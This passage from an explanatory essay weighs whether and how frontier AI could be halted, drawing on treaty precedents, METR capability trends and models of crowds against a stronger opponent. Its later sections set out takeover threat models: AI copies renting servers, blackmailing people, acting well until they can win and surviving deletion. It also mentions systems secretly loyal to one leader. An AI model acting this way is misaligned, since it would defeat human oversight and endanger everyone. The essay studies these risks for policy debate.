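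Scher and colleagues look to arms control for precedents, especially the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) between Washington and Moscow. The 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which required each to give up more than 4,000 warheads. Each side was responsible for verifying the other's compliance. They told each other where their weapons were, and kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make checking easier. These two measures closely resemble declaring chip clusters and gathering them in a few places.

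START also shows how slow and fragile such agreements can be. The first treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Russia suspended its participation in the last one, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show a measure is politically possible, not that it would work for AI. A few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands each, but Scher and colleagues think a single hidden superintelligence could kill everyone. Chips are also harder to inspect than warheads, because the same chip can run a permitted chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next.

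### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign yet. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. The studies Hatz reviewed give some idea of what might be missing. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. One of these studies argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

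A small gap between American and Chinese AI may help negotiations, since a freeze would not leave China years behind. The small gap would help less with countries such as India or France, which would have to accept inspections under rules that only Washington and Beijing could veto. Scher and colleagues allow for other powerful countries to join the council that makes these decisions.

Countries might also cheat. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers. Even an honest government would struggle to prove it was hiding nothing. Since the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country that left could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the others much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but it would also take away AI services people already use.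 Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise.

Governments could abuse the new powers they would gain from tracking chips and interviewing scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't would see decades of surveillance to prevent something that might never have happened.

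Enforcement is the most dangerous part. The draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions but allows countries to disrupt a project by other means if these fail. That might mean sabotage or an air strike if the project is in a small state. Trying to disrupt a nuclear power's project could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. Without a credible threat of disruption, though, a country that thought superintelligence would make it invulnerable might accept the sanctions and continue.

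### Whether a halt helps careless builders

Until there is such a treaty, opponents in one country have to answer the charge that stopping a project would let somebody worse take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that builders willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs had far fewer resources than a frontier company. The warning also applies if nobody halts, because a careful company that stays in the race has to keep up with the careless ones.

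The charge is more serious the more the outcome depends on how careful the winner is. Yudkowsky and Soares think any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, so in their view it makes no difference who builds it. For people who think precautions could work, the seriousness of the charge depends on how likely rivals are to stop too.

Let *a* be the chance of disaster if the careful builder finishes first, *b* the higher chance if its rival does, and *q* the chance that the rival also stops after the careful builder halts. Carrying on has a risk of *a*. Halting has a risk of (1 − *q*) × *b*, if a halt by both prevents the disaster. Halting is therefore safer when

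*q > 1 − a/b*

If the careful builder has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and the rival has a 30 percent chance, it is safer for the careful builder to halt as long as the chance that the rival also halts is above one in three. If the figures are 10 and 40 percent, that chance has to be above 75 percent. This calculation is tilted toward continuing, because it assumes the careful builder would otherwise win and leaves out the benefit of the months gained by halting. But it also assumes that a halt by both would last, and it leaves out what people would lose by going without more advanced AI.

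People who accept that stopping alone would give rivals the lead can still ask for a conditional halt, as Michael Trazzi did during his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. Congress, for example, could pass a ban that took effect once China adopted an equivalent one and let inspectors in. A conditional promise avoids giving up the lead, and rivals know exactly what they would have to do. But if every government waits for the others to meet its conditions, the race continues.

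## How the chance to stop a project runs out

By the time governments agree to stop, they may have lost the means to do it. Barnett starts from a plan much like the treaty by Scher and colleagues and lists 15 developments that could make such a plan unworkable before anyone tries it.

Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt. The list is still useful to people who don't favor one, because a government that opposes a halt today would need working controls if it later changed its mind.

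The plan aims to prevent any system that Barnett considers "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers an AI that could cause a catastrophe, help build an AI that could, or do either after being modified. An otherwise harmless model that was excellent at AI research would therefore count. On this definition, the chance to stop a project could run out well before superintelligence exists.

### What could make a halt unworkable

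Barnett sorts the 15 developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Developers learn to deceive the monitoring |
| Weaker training limits | Training gets cheaper; new kinds of AI need less computing, or models gain ability by running for longer | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
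| Dangerous models | Somebody builds one, releases one, or releases one that can operate without people | | |
| Lost political will | | Society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes, for example through a war between the United States and China | AI companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody will punish violators |

Chips are physical objects, so a determined government could still collect them after losing track of them. But smuggled chips leave no sales records to follow, and a country may hide others in military buildings. Barnett thinks it would be much easier to track new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Inspectors can reverse deceptive use of monitored chips by having the chips switched off and checking that they stay off, but this crude remedy would also end the permitted AI services running on them.

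Most of the items Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or files. Once researchers have published a cheaper way to train a model, no law can make everyone forget it. Barnett rates training across many small sites less severely, since governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Either response would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

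Political problems are easier to reverse, because leaders can change their minds. But a political problem can cause an irreversible one. If countries refuse inspections for three years and then relent, somebody may have built a dangerous model in the meantime. Barnett's ratings are one researcher's judgments, and another researcher might move several items by a column.

### Stopping a training run and stopping a finished model

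A training run is a much better target for opponents than the model it produces. The run uses thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, and a developer who has to stop early is left with an unfinished model. Barnett notes that the finished model can run on a few chips, whereas training it needed 10,000 or more.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 could hold a one-terabyte model, about the size of the largest open-weight models. A cluster of 16 would be just small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty, and an ordinary office building can supply the 20 or so kilowatts it would use. Ten thousand H100s need more than 12 megawatts, which a utility would notice. After training such a model, those 10,000 chips could run 625 copies of it.

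A government that failed to stop the training run would therefore have to watch far smaller clusters and check what people were doing with them. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because copies could survive. Developers save many versions of a model during training and spread copies across their chips. An employee or a spy might have taken one before the inspectors arrived, and the developer could secretly keep one more easily than anyone else.

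A developer that deleted every copy of its model could not prove it had done so, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Under START, inspectors could confirm that a bomber had been destroyed by looking at the pieces. Deleting one copy of a file doesn't show that no others remain, so rival governments might assume that the model still existed and build their own.

If the developer had shared the model with only a few partners, the authorities might still stop it from spreading further. After a public release, they would have to find everyone who had downloaded it. If the system could rent servers and copy itself to them, the search could become an open conflict with the AI.

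A stolen copy of a model is less useful than the project that built it. Someone with 16 chips can run the model slowly but can't train its successor, and today's models soon fall behind newer ones. This is why Barnett worries most about models that can do AI research. Just running such a model could turn up training methods that need less compute, which would help people with few chips build something more powerful.

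### How cheaper training weakens a ban

Human researchers already keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, a run that takes *N* chips today will take

*N / gᵗ*

chips after *t* years. With threefold savings a year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly savings that range from threefold to sixtyfold.

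| Savings per year | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 5 years 10 months |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 years 10 months |
| 60-fold | 167 | 3 | 1 | 1 year 7 months |

Starting from 100,000 chips adds about two years to the last column if yearly savings are threefold, but only about seven months if they are sixtyfold. So the estimate of yearly savings matters more than the size of today's runs, and the experts disagree most about that estimate.

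The figures in the table are for the same type of chip and the same length of run. A developer willing to train for three times as long would need a third as many chips. The figures also depend on research continuing at the same pace during a halt, which is doubtful because researchers test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing, and a ban on large clusters would take much of it away.

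Barnett expects any halt of more than a few months to need restrictions on research like those in the treaty. A government would probably notice if the leading researchers all disappeared into a secret program, but the restrictions would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

### The speed of politics and the speed of AI

METR measures the progress of AI models by their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

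At that rate, time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. A time horizon of 27 hours would become one of nearly 14 years of full-time human work. American voters next elect a Congress in November 2028, more than six doublings from now. The campaign against GM crops in Europe was one of the faster victories over a large industry, and it still took about two and a half years from Greenpeace's first Europe-wide campaign to the moratorium, long enough for eight doublings.

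This comparison makes politics look slower than it has to be. Movements spend most of their time preparing, and governments can act quickly once they want to. Angela Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives within days of the Fukushima disaster, after activists had been organizing for more than 35 years. Opponents of frontier AI have also been preparing for some time, so they won't be starting from nothing in December 2026.

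The thousandfold figure depends heavily on which past period one extrapolates from. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over its whole data set but 131 days since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | What a 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | About 48-fold | 8 months of full-time work |
| 131 days | About 330-fold | 4½ years |
| 3.6 months | About 1,000-fold | Nearly 14 years |

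Recent forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, though it is based on a newer and harder set of tasks.

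METR's measurements may be more reliable for the trend in time horizons than for their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

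More importantly, these tasks may not resemble the work that matters. Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Models did much worse when METR tried tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

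Data from inside AI companies also suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check the claim about Anthropic because it has not published comparable data.

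A doubled time horizon also does not necessarily mean that a model is twice as capable or twice as dangerous. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to when the point of no return will arrive, though they show that models are changing a great deal between elections.

The pace could also increase as AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence,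 according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If progress stayed twice as fast, a three-year campaign would face what used to be six years of change.

### What the public cannot see

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their work. Opponents of frontier AI might share that concern, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help every company that read it. But without the evidence, the public has to trust METR's conclusion, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

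The public version of a document can also sound more confident than the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and said the real figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

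The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic uses a threshold of this kind to decide when it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

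AI companies also use models internally before they release them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, including one it calls only "Model 2". Most people can react only to products they have used or read about, so public debate may always be about an older system. If a company uses a model internally for about four months before announcing it, the public is roughly one doubling behind. A company that kept its best research model to itself could get much further ahead.

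Rules often focus more on a model's release than on its internal use. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, criticized Anthropic for adopting a safety framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Flexibility has some value when the technology changes every few months, but it leaves the company to decide when an unreleased model has become too dangerous to use.

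Barnett warns that a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Barnett's suggested remedies include compulsory reports on new abilities and accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and government inspectors who work permanently at AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. None of these would require the public to see technical secrets. But a movement would then depend on inspectors to warn it of danger, and on the government to allow those warnings.

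### When powerful people need fewer others

Public opposition is strong partly because powerful people depend on others. Employers need workers, armies need soldiers, and governments need taxpayers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because of this dependence. As AI replaces people, institutions would have less reason to serve them, even if no AI tried to seize power. People's influence might decline too gradually to provoke a crisis, and they might lose the ability to reverse the decline before they recognized it.

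In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future in which AI does most of the work with countries that depend on oil revenue. A ruler who can pay the army with oil money doesn't need a productive population, and so has less reason to provide good schools or political rights. Advanced AI could give governments and companies a similar source of wealth. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, the government might collect much of that money from a few companies instead, and would have more reason to protect them from voters.

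Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the wealth. The comparison suggests that people should secure their rights to the income from AI while they still have the power to demand them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody could also train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself. Chenoweth and Stephan think that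 winning over soldiers and officials helps large nonviolent movements succeed, but protesters would then have fewer of them to win over.

However, automation might not weaken strikes at AI companies steadily. Engineers might have the most leverage shortly before they lose it altogether. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a company's research but can't do the remaining 10 percent. If that part is essential, a walkout by the few people who do it could stop all the research, and the company would struggle to replace them. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that choosing what to investigate may be such a bottleneck.

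People may also become more dependent on AI as companies' need for them declines. Barnett expects the drawbacks of a halt to become more obvious as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life. Investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving, and some users have grown attached to AI companions. Some people's retirement savings have also depended on Anthropic's success since its shares went on sale.

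AI companies have the money to encourage this dependence. Barnett mentions one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site attacking its critics.

A halt that left existing models running would spare people most of this disruption. But it would have to come before anyone built a dangerous model, and countries would have to trust the monitoring. Without that trust, they might insist on switching the chips off, which would harm a society that used AI in its hospitals and payrolls far more than one that used it mainly to write emails.

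### Why people might resist in time

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like Kulveit's portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička observes that these accounts include many ways for one problem to worsen another, but hardly any in which people notice the problem and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues assume that an AI-assisted security force could contain a revolt. Jedlička replies that earlier periods of rapid technological change repeatedly produced organized resistance.

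Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. The second group may include many skilled professionals, who are better placed to organize than the textile workers of 1811. People might also revolt before superintelligence exists, because they expect it to arrive. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed moment when AI progress becomes uncontrollable.

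This is a good objection to any forecast in which nobody resists, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who lost, and concedes that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. People would also have to resist while they still had something to withhold.

Harm from AI could make public opposition come sooner. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", a few months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Painter (2026) noted in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that interest and concern about where AI was heading had recently risen. Barnett also concedes that lost jobs and criminal uses of AI could offset public support for it. An early, alarming incident therefore gives opponents a better chance of winning, unless it involves a model that nobody can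 take back.

### How much time may be left

In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who is known for expecting slow progress, gave 2040 as a median estimate for the full automation of work. Fourteen years would be enough for several elections and even for a treaty as slow as START. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. By that estimate, a movement that planned for 2040 would have the same chance of being much too late.

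Current models do not seem to have passed the point of no return. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

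The review relied on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about what kept the risk low, that protection will weaken as the models become more capable. Better safeguards could replace it, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is. According to Barnett, researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they can't predict a model's abilities before training it. They also have no reliable test for whether a system could start improving AI without human help. So nobody, including a project's opponents, can prove that time is short or has already run out.

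Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early. They could require new chips to report their location, keep advanced chip factories in few countries, and fund research on how to distinguish training from inference. These measures would not halt a project by themselves, and Barnett considers them cheap. But they would burden some people more than others. Barnett also wants to discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would then have to rent computing from large companies. A university or a small country might reasonably object to depending on those companies so that governments can keep an option they may never use.

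## Many weak agents against one capable agent

If people united against a powerful AI while they could still stop it, they would outnumber it by billions, but it might be cleverer than any of them. Greater numbers sometimes make up for lesser ability. Chess offers a simple way to test this, because one champion can play a crowd that votes on each move.

### Champions against crowds

Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played such a game over the internet in 1999. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the other side, which played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, checkmated a team of about 70,000 people after 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess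 player*. Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, drew against more than 143,000 people in 2025.

The crowd that did best was also the largest, but three games are too few to show that size was the reason. Carlsen had already drawn against an online crowd in 2002, at age 11, and beaten a Norwegian one in 2014. Most of the 143,000 players also took little part. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, an average of about 16,000 a move, or one player in nine.

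The crowds had a lot of help. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd in 1996, and Microsoft, which hosted Kasparov's game, worried that Kasparov's opponents would blunder early, so it recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered ideas from the crowd's online forum into a single analysis of how the game might continue, and kept it up to date. Players much stronger than Krush began to contribute. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including one where the other three advisers all preferred a different move. In effect, Kasparov was playing a few dozen serious analysts whom a large number of other voters trusted.

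Carlsen's opponents nearly lost a piece on the fifth move, when 35 percent of them voted for a blunder and a sound move beat it by only 700 votes. One of their five coaches said the voters later became more organized and began looking out for moves that could lose them the game. They had 24 hours for each vote, which gave them time to discuss those moves.

A crowd fighting a superintelligence would lack most of these advantages.

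| What helped the chess crowds | Open conflict with a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| They had about a day for each move, and the champion had to wait | The AI could act many times while people were still talking |
| Strong players advised them | No human expert would understand the AI's plans as well as the AI did, though weaker AI systems might help |
| Everyone could see the whole board | The AI could hide what it was doing |
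| Everyone wanted the same result | People would disagree about whether the AI was dangerous, and some would profit from it |
| They faced one opponent, who could not vote | The AI could copy itself, pay people and join the discussion under false names |
| They could lose and play again | There might be no second attempt |

A campaign against an AI company before superintelligence exists is closer to the chess games. Its members have months to argue and can consult experts, and the largest data centers are hard to hide.

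The gap in ability would also be smaller. The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above Carlsen, and under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind is expected to score about 1 percent of the points. Ratings for people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but a crowd that can only just draw with Carlsen should expect to lose badly to a good program.

### When a majority is likely to be right

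The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem in 1785 that explains when a crowd can be wiser than its members. It assumes that a group votes on two options, one of which is correct. It also assumes that each person has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly and that nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's.

Suppose three people vote and each is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, more often than any one of them. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

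*P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

| Voters | Each is right 49% of the time | Each is right 51% of the time | Each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 60% |
| 101 | 42% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 98% | Almost 100% |

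If 10,001 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, about 5,100 should choose correctly, which is about 100 more than a majority needs. Chance typically moves that total by only about 50 votes, so the majority is rarely wrong. If each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority is usually wrong, and adding more voters makes a wrong result more likely.

If an AI company's chatbots made each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the danger, a large electorate would almost always reach the wrong answer. This assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but real voters read the same news and listen to the same experts.

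Suppose 10,001 people each copy one of five coaches, who have about equal followings and are each right 60 percent of the time. The crowd is then only as accurate as a vote among the five coaches, which is right 68 percent of the time, and adding another million followers wouldn't help.

In *Jury Theorems*, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence, and most jury theorems require both. They reject the conclusion that a huge crowd is infallible but accept the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. The tension appeared in Krush's game, where voters chose better moves because they trusted the same analysis, but if Krush had missed something, thousands of them would have missed it too.

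A crowd that reaches the right answer still has to act on it. Three in ten American adults favored stopping powerful AI in Quinnipiac's poll, but even if they are all right, their opinion alone doesn't shut down the data centers.

### When numbers win a fight

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers matter in battle. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of fighters on two sides, and let *a* and *b* measure how effective each fighter is. If everyone can shoot at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

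*dA/dt = −bB* and *dB/dt = −aA*

Dividing one equation by the other shows that *aA² − bB²* stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger term wins, and the two are evenly matched when

*aA² = bB²*

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a bigger force does more damage and also takes longer to destroy. One fighter facing *N* weaker opponents who attack together must therefore be *N²* times as effective as each of them to match them. If they attack one at a time, the linear law applies, and the fighter needs to be only *N* times as effective. If they attack in successive groups, the requirement falls between *N* and *N²*.

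| How 1,000 weak fighters attack | Effectiveness the lone fighter needs, compared with one of them |
|---|---|
| All together | 1,000,000 times |
| In 10 groups of 100, one group after another | 100,000 times |
| One at a time | 1,000 times |

Under the square law, the lone fighter weakens gradually as it takes damage. If it kept full strength until it died, it would need about half as much effectiveness against a united attack, but it would still have to be far more than *N* times as effective as each attacker.

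Coordination can matter more than recruitment. In this model, a thousand people who act together are as hard to beat as a million who come one at a time. The model describes gunfights, but it is a useful comparison for politics. An AI company can more easily handle a hostile council this year, a lawsuit next year and a walkout the year after than all three in one month. The free-rider problem makes such a joint effort harder to organize.

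The model also leaves out morale. The Vietnamese general Võ Nguyên Giáp reportedly told the French that they could kill ten of his men for every one they lost and he would still win. The actual ratio was about three to one, and the French withdrew. Committed people can outlast a stronger army if its country gets tired of the war, but an AI might not get tired.

Applying the model to AI has two more serious problems. If the weak fighters can't hurt the strong one at all, *b* is zero and their numbers don't help. A million protesters who don't know where an AI is running are in that position. The AI may also be able to make enough copies of itself to become the larger force, and then the square law works in its favor.

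### An AI as a population

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI could beat humanity through numbers even if no copy were cleverer than a skilled person. Karnofsky assumes rather than argues that AI systems would coordinate against people, and considers who would win if they did.

The argument starts from the difference in cost between training a model and running it. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Using rough estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy at human level takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run the model for

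*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds*

or about 300 million years. A developer could spend this on 300 million copies working for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

These figures were for an AI that might arrive around 2036. If each copy took the same computing power to run, the computing power used for a training run a thousand times smaller could run about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly the population of a medium-sized city.

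Developers already run large groups of AI agents on one problem. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If each agent worked at a person's pace, their combined effort would equal about 440 years of full-time work. The result shows that thousands of copies can combine their work on something very hard. It is little evidence of whether they would cooperate against their developer, because the developer had given them this task.

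Governments have also begun to think in these terms. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

### Whether people could unplug it

Karnofsky concedes that the ability to switch off servers would hinder a hostile AI. But he thinks the AI systems could get around this by setting up what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run safely. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers for them. Or they might break into a company's computers and make it look as if they were still doing the company's work.

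Breaking into computers has become cheaper since Karnofsky wrote. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team should be harder to break into.

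But a population of hundreds of millions would be difficult to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for at most ten of Karnofsky's copies. Three hundred million copies would need about 30 million of these chips and, with cooling, nearly 40 gigawatts of electricity, more than two-fifths of Texas's record demand. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but with anything like today's hardware, a huge population seems unlikely to fit in the small, perhaps underground, space that Karnofsky suggests. It would probably have to run in data centers that people had built for it and could see.

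Karnofsky expects people to build the AI systems willingly, because the systems would be profitable. In this scenario they mostly behave well while their numbers grow, like rebels who wait to attack until they can win. There would probably be warning signs, but revolutions can go from scattered incidents to open fighting very quickly. One reader objected that people could also start fighting back quickly, and that nearly everyone would share an interest in stopping the AI. The reader didn't think the objection was strong, because people have coordinated badly on other global problems.

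A cautious world that allowed human-level AI to use only a tiny share of its chips would have a different weakness, because a single escaped copy could find plenty of computing power to rent or steal. The researcher Carl Shulman compares this to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Tracking the chips, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would require, would reduce this danger.

### Power that belongs to groups

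Grace agrees that power comes from numbers and cooperation, but uses this to argue that AI is less dangerous than it seems. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might save a lot of work on one such project, but it couldn't do the work of a hundred thousand people on all of them.

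Grace also points out that cleverer creatures don't always rule the others. For example, elephants don't control gnats. Among people, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, which is useful but far from enough to control everyone else. A person twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, only the means to buy a larger share of what everyone else makes.

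On this view, an AI system of roughly human ability would join the existing economy. It would sell its work, its owner would get the money, and people could use its discoveries too. People would also be improving, because their AI tools could do much of what an independent AI could. The Navier–Stokes result fits this picture so far, since OpenAI got the credit, anyone can read the proof, and the 10,000 agents got nothing.

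But Grace's examples also have limits. Gnats survive partly because elephants have no reason to get rid of them, and people have driven many species to extinction without trying. The comparison with von Neumann works only for a single AI. A hundred thousand copies of an AI as clever as von Neumann would be as large a group as the Manhattan Project's workforce, and much more talented.

Grace agrees that AI systems with as much total ability as a million modern civilizations could probably take over. So she and Karnofsky disagree more about whether people would let a huge, united population of AI systems form than about what it could do. Whether one forms depends on how many copies companies run, what jobs they give them, and whether the copies work for their owners or for each other.

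### What an AI would still need from people

For now, people also run the power stations, repair the data centers and make the chips. Barnett describes current chip manufacturing as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed. An AI that killed the people who make chips before robots could replace them would have to run on a shrinking stock of aging hardware. A sensible AI would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and working until it no longer needed them.

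This dependence gives people leverage only if they know about the danger and act together. Power station workers who cut the electricity to an AI might also cut it to hospitals, so most would want to be very sure of the danger first. An AI could also pay workers through an ordinary company, so they never learned who their real employer was. The leverage also shrinks as machines take over the work.

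Cutting the power would shut down most copies, but a few could keep running on diesel generators, since one copy needs only a handful of chips. These couldn't do much research or run many robots, which would give people more time to search for them.

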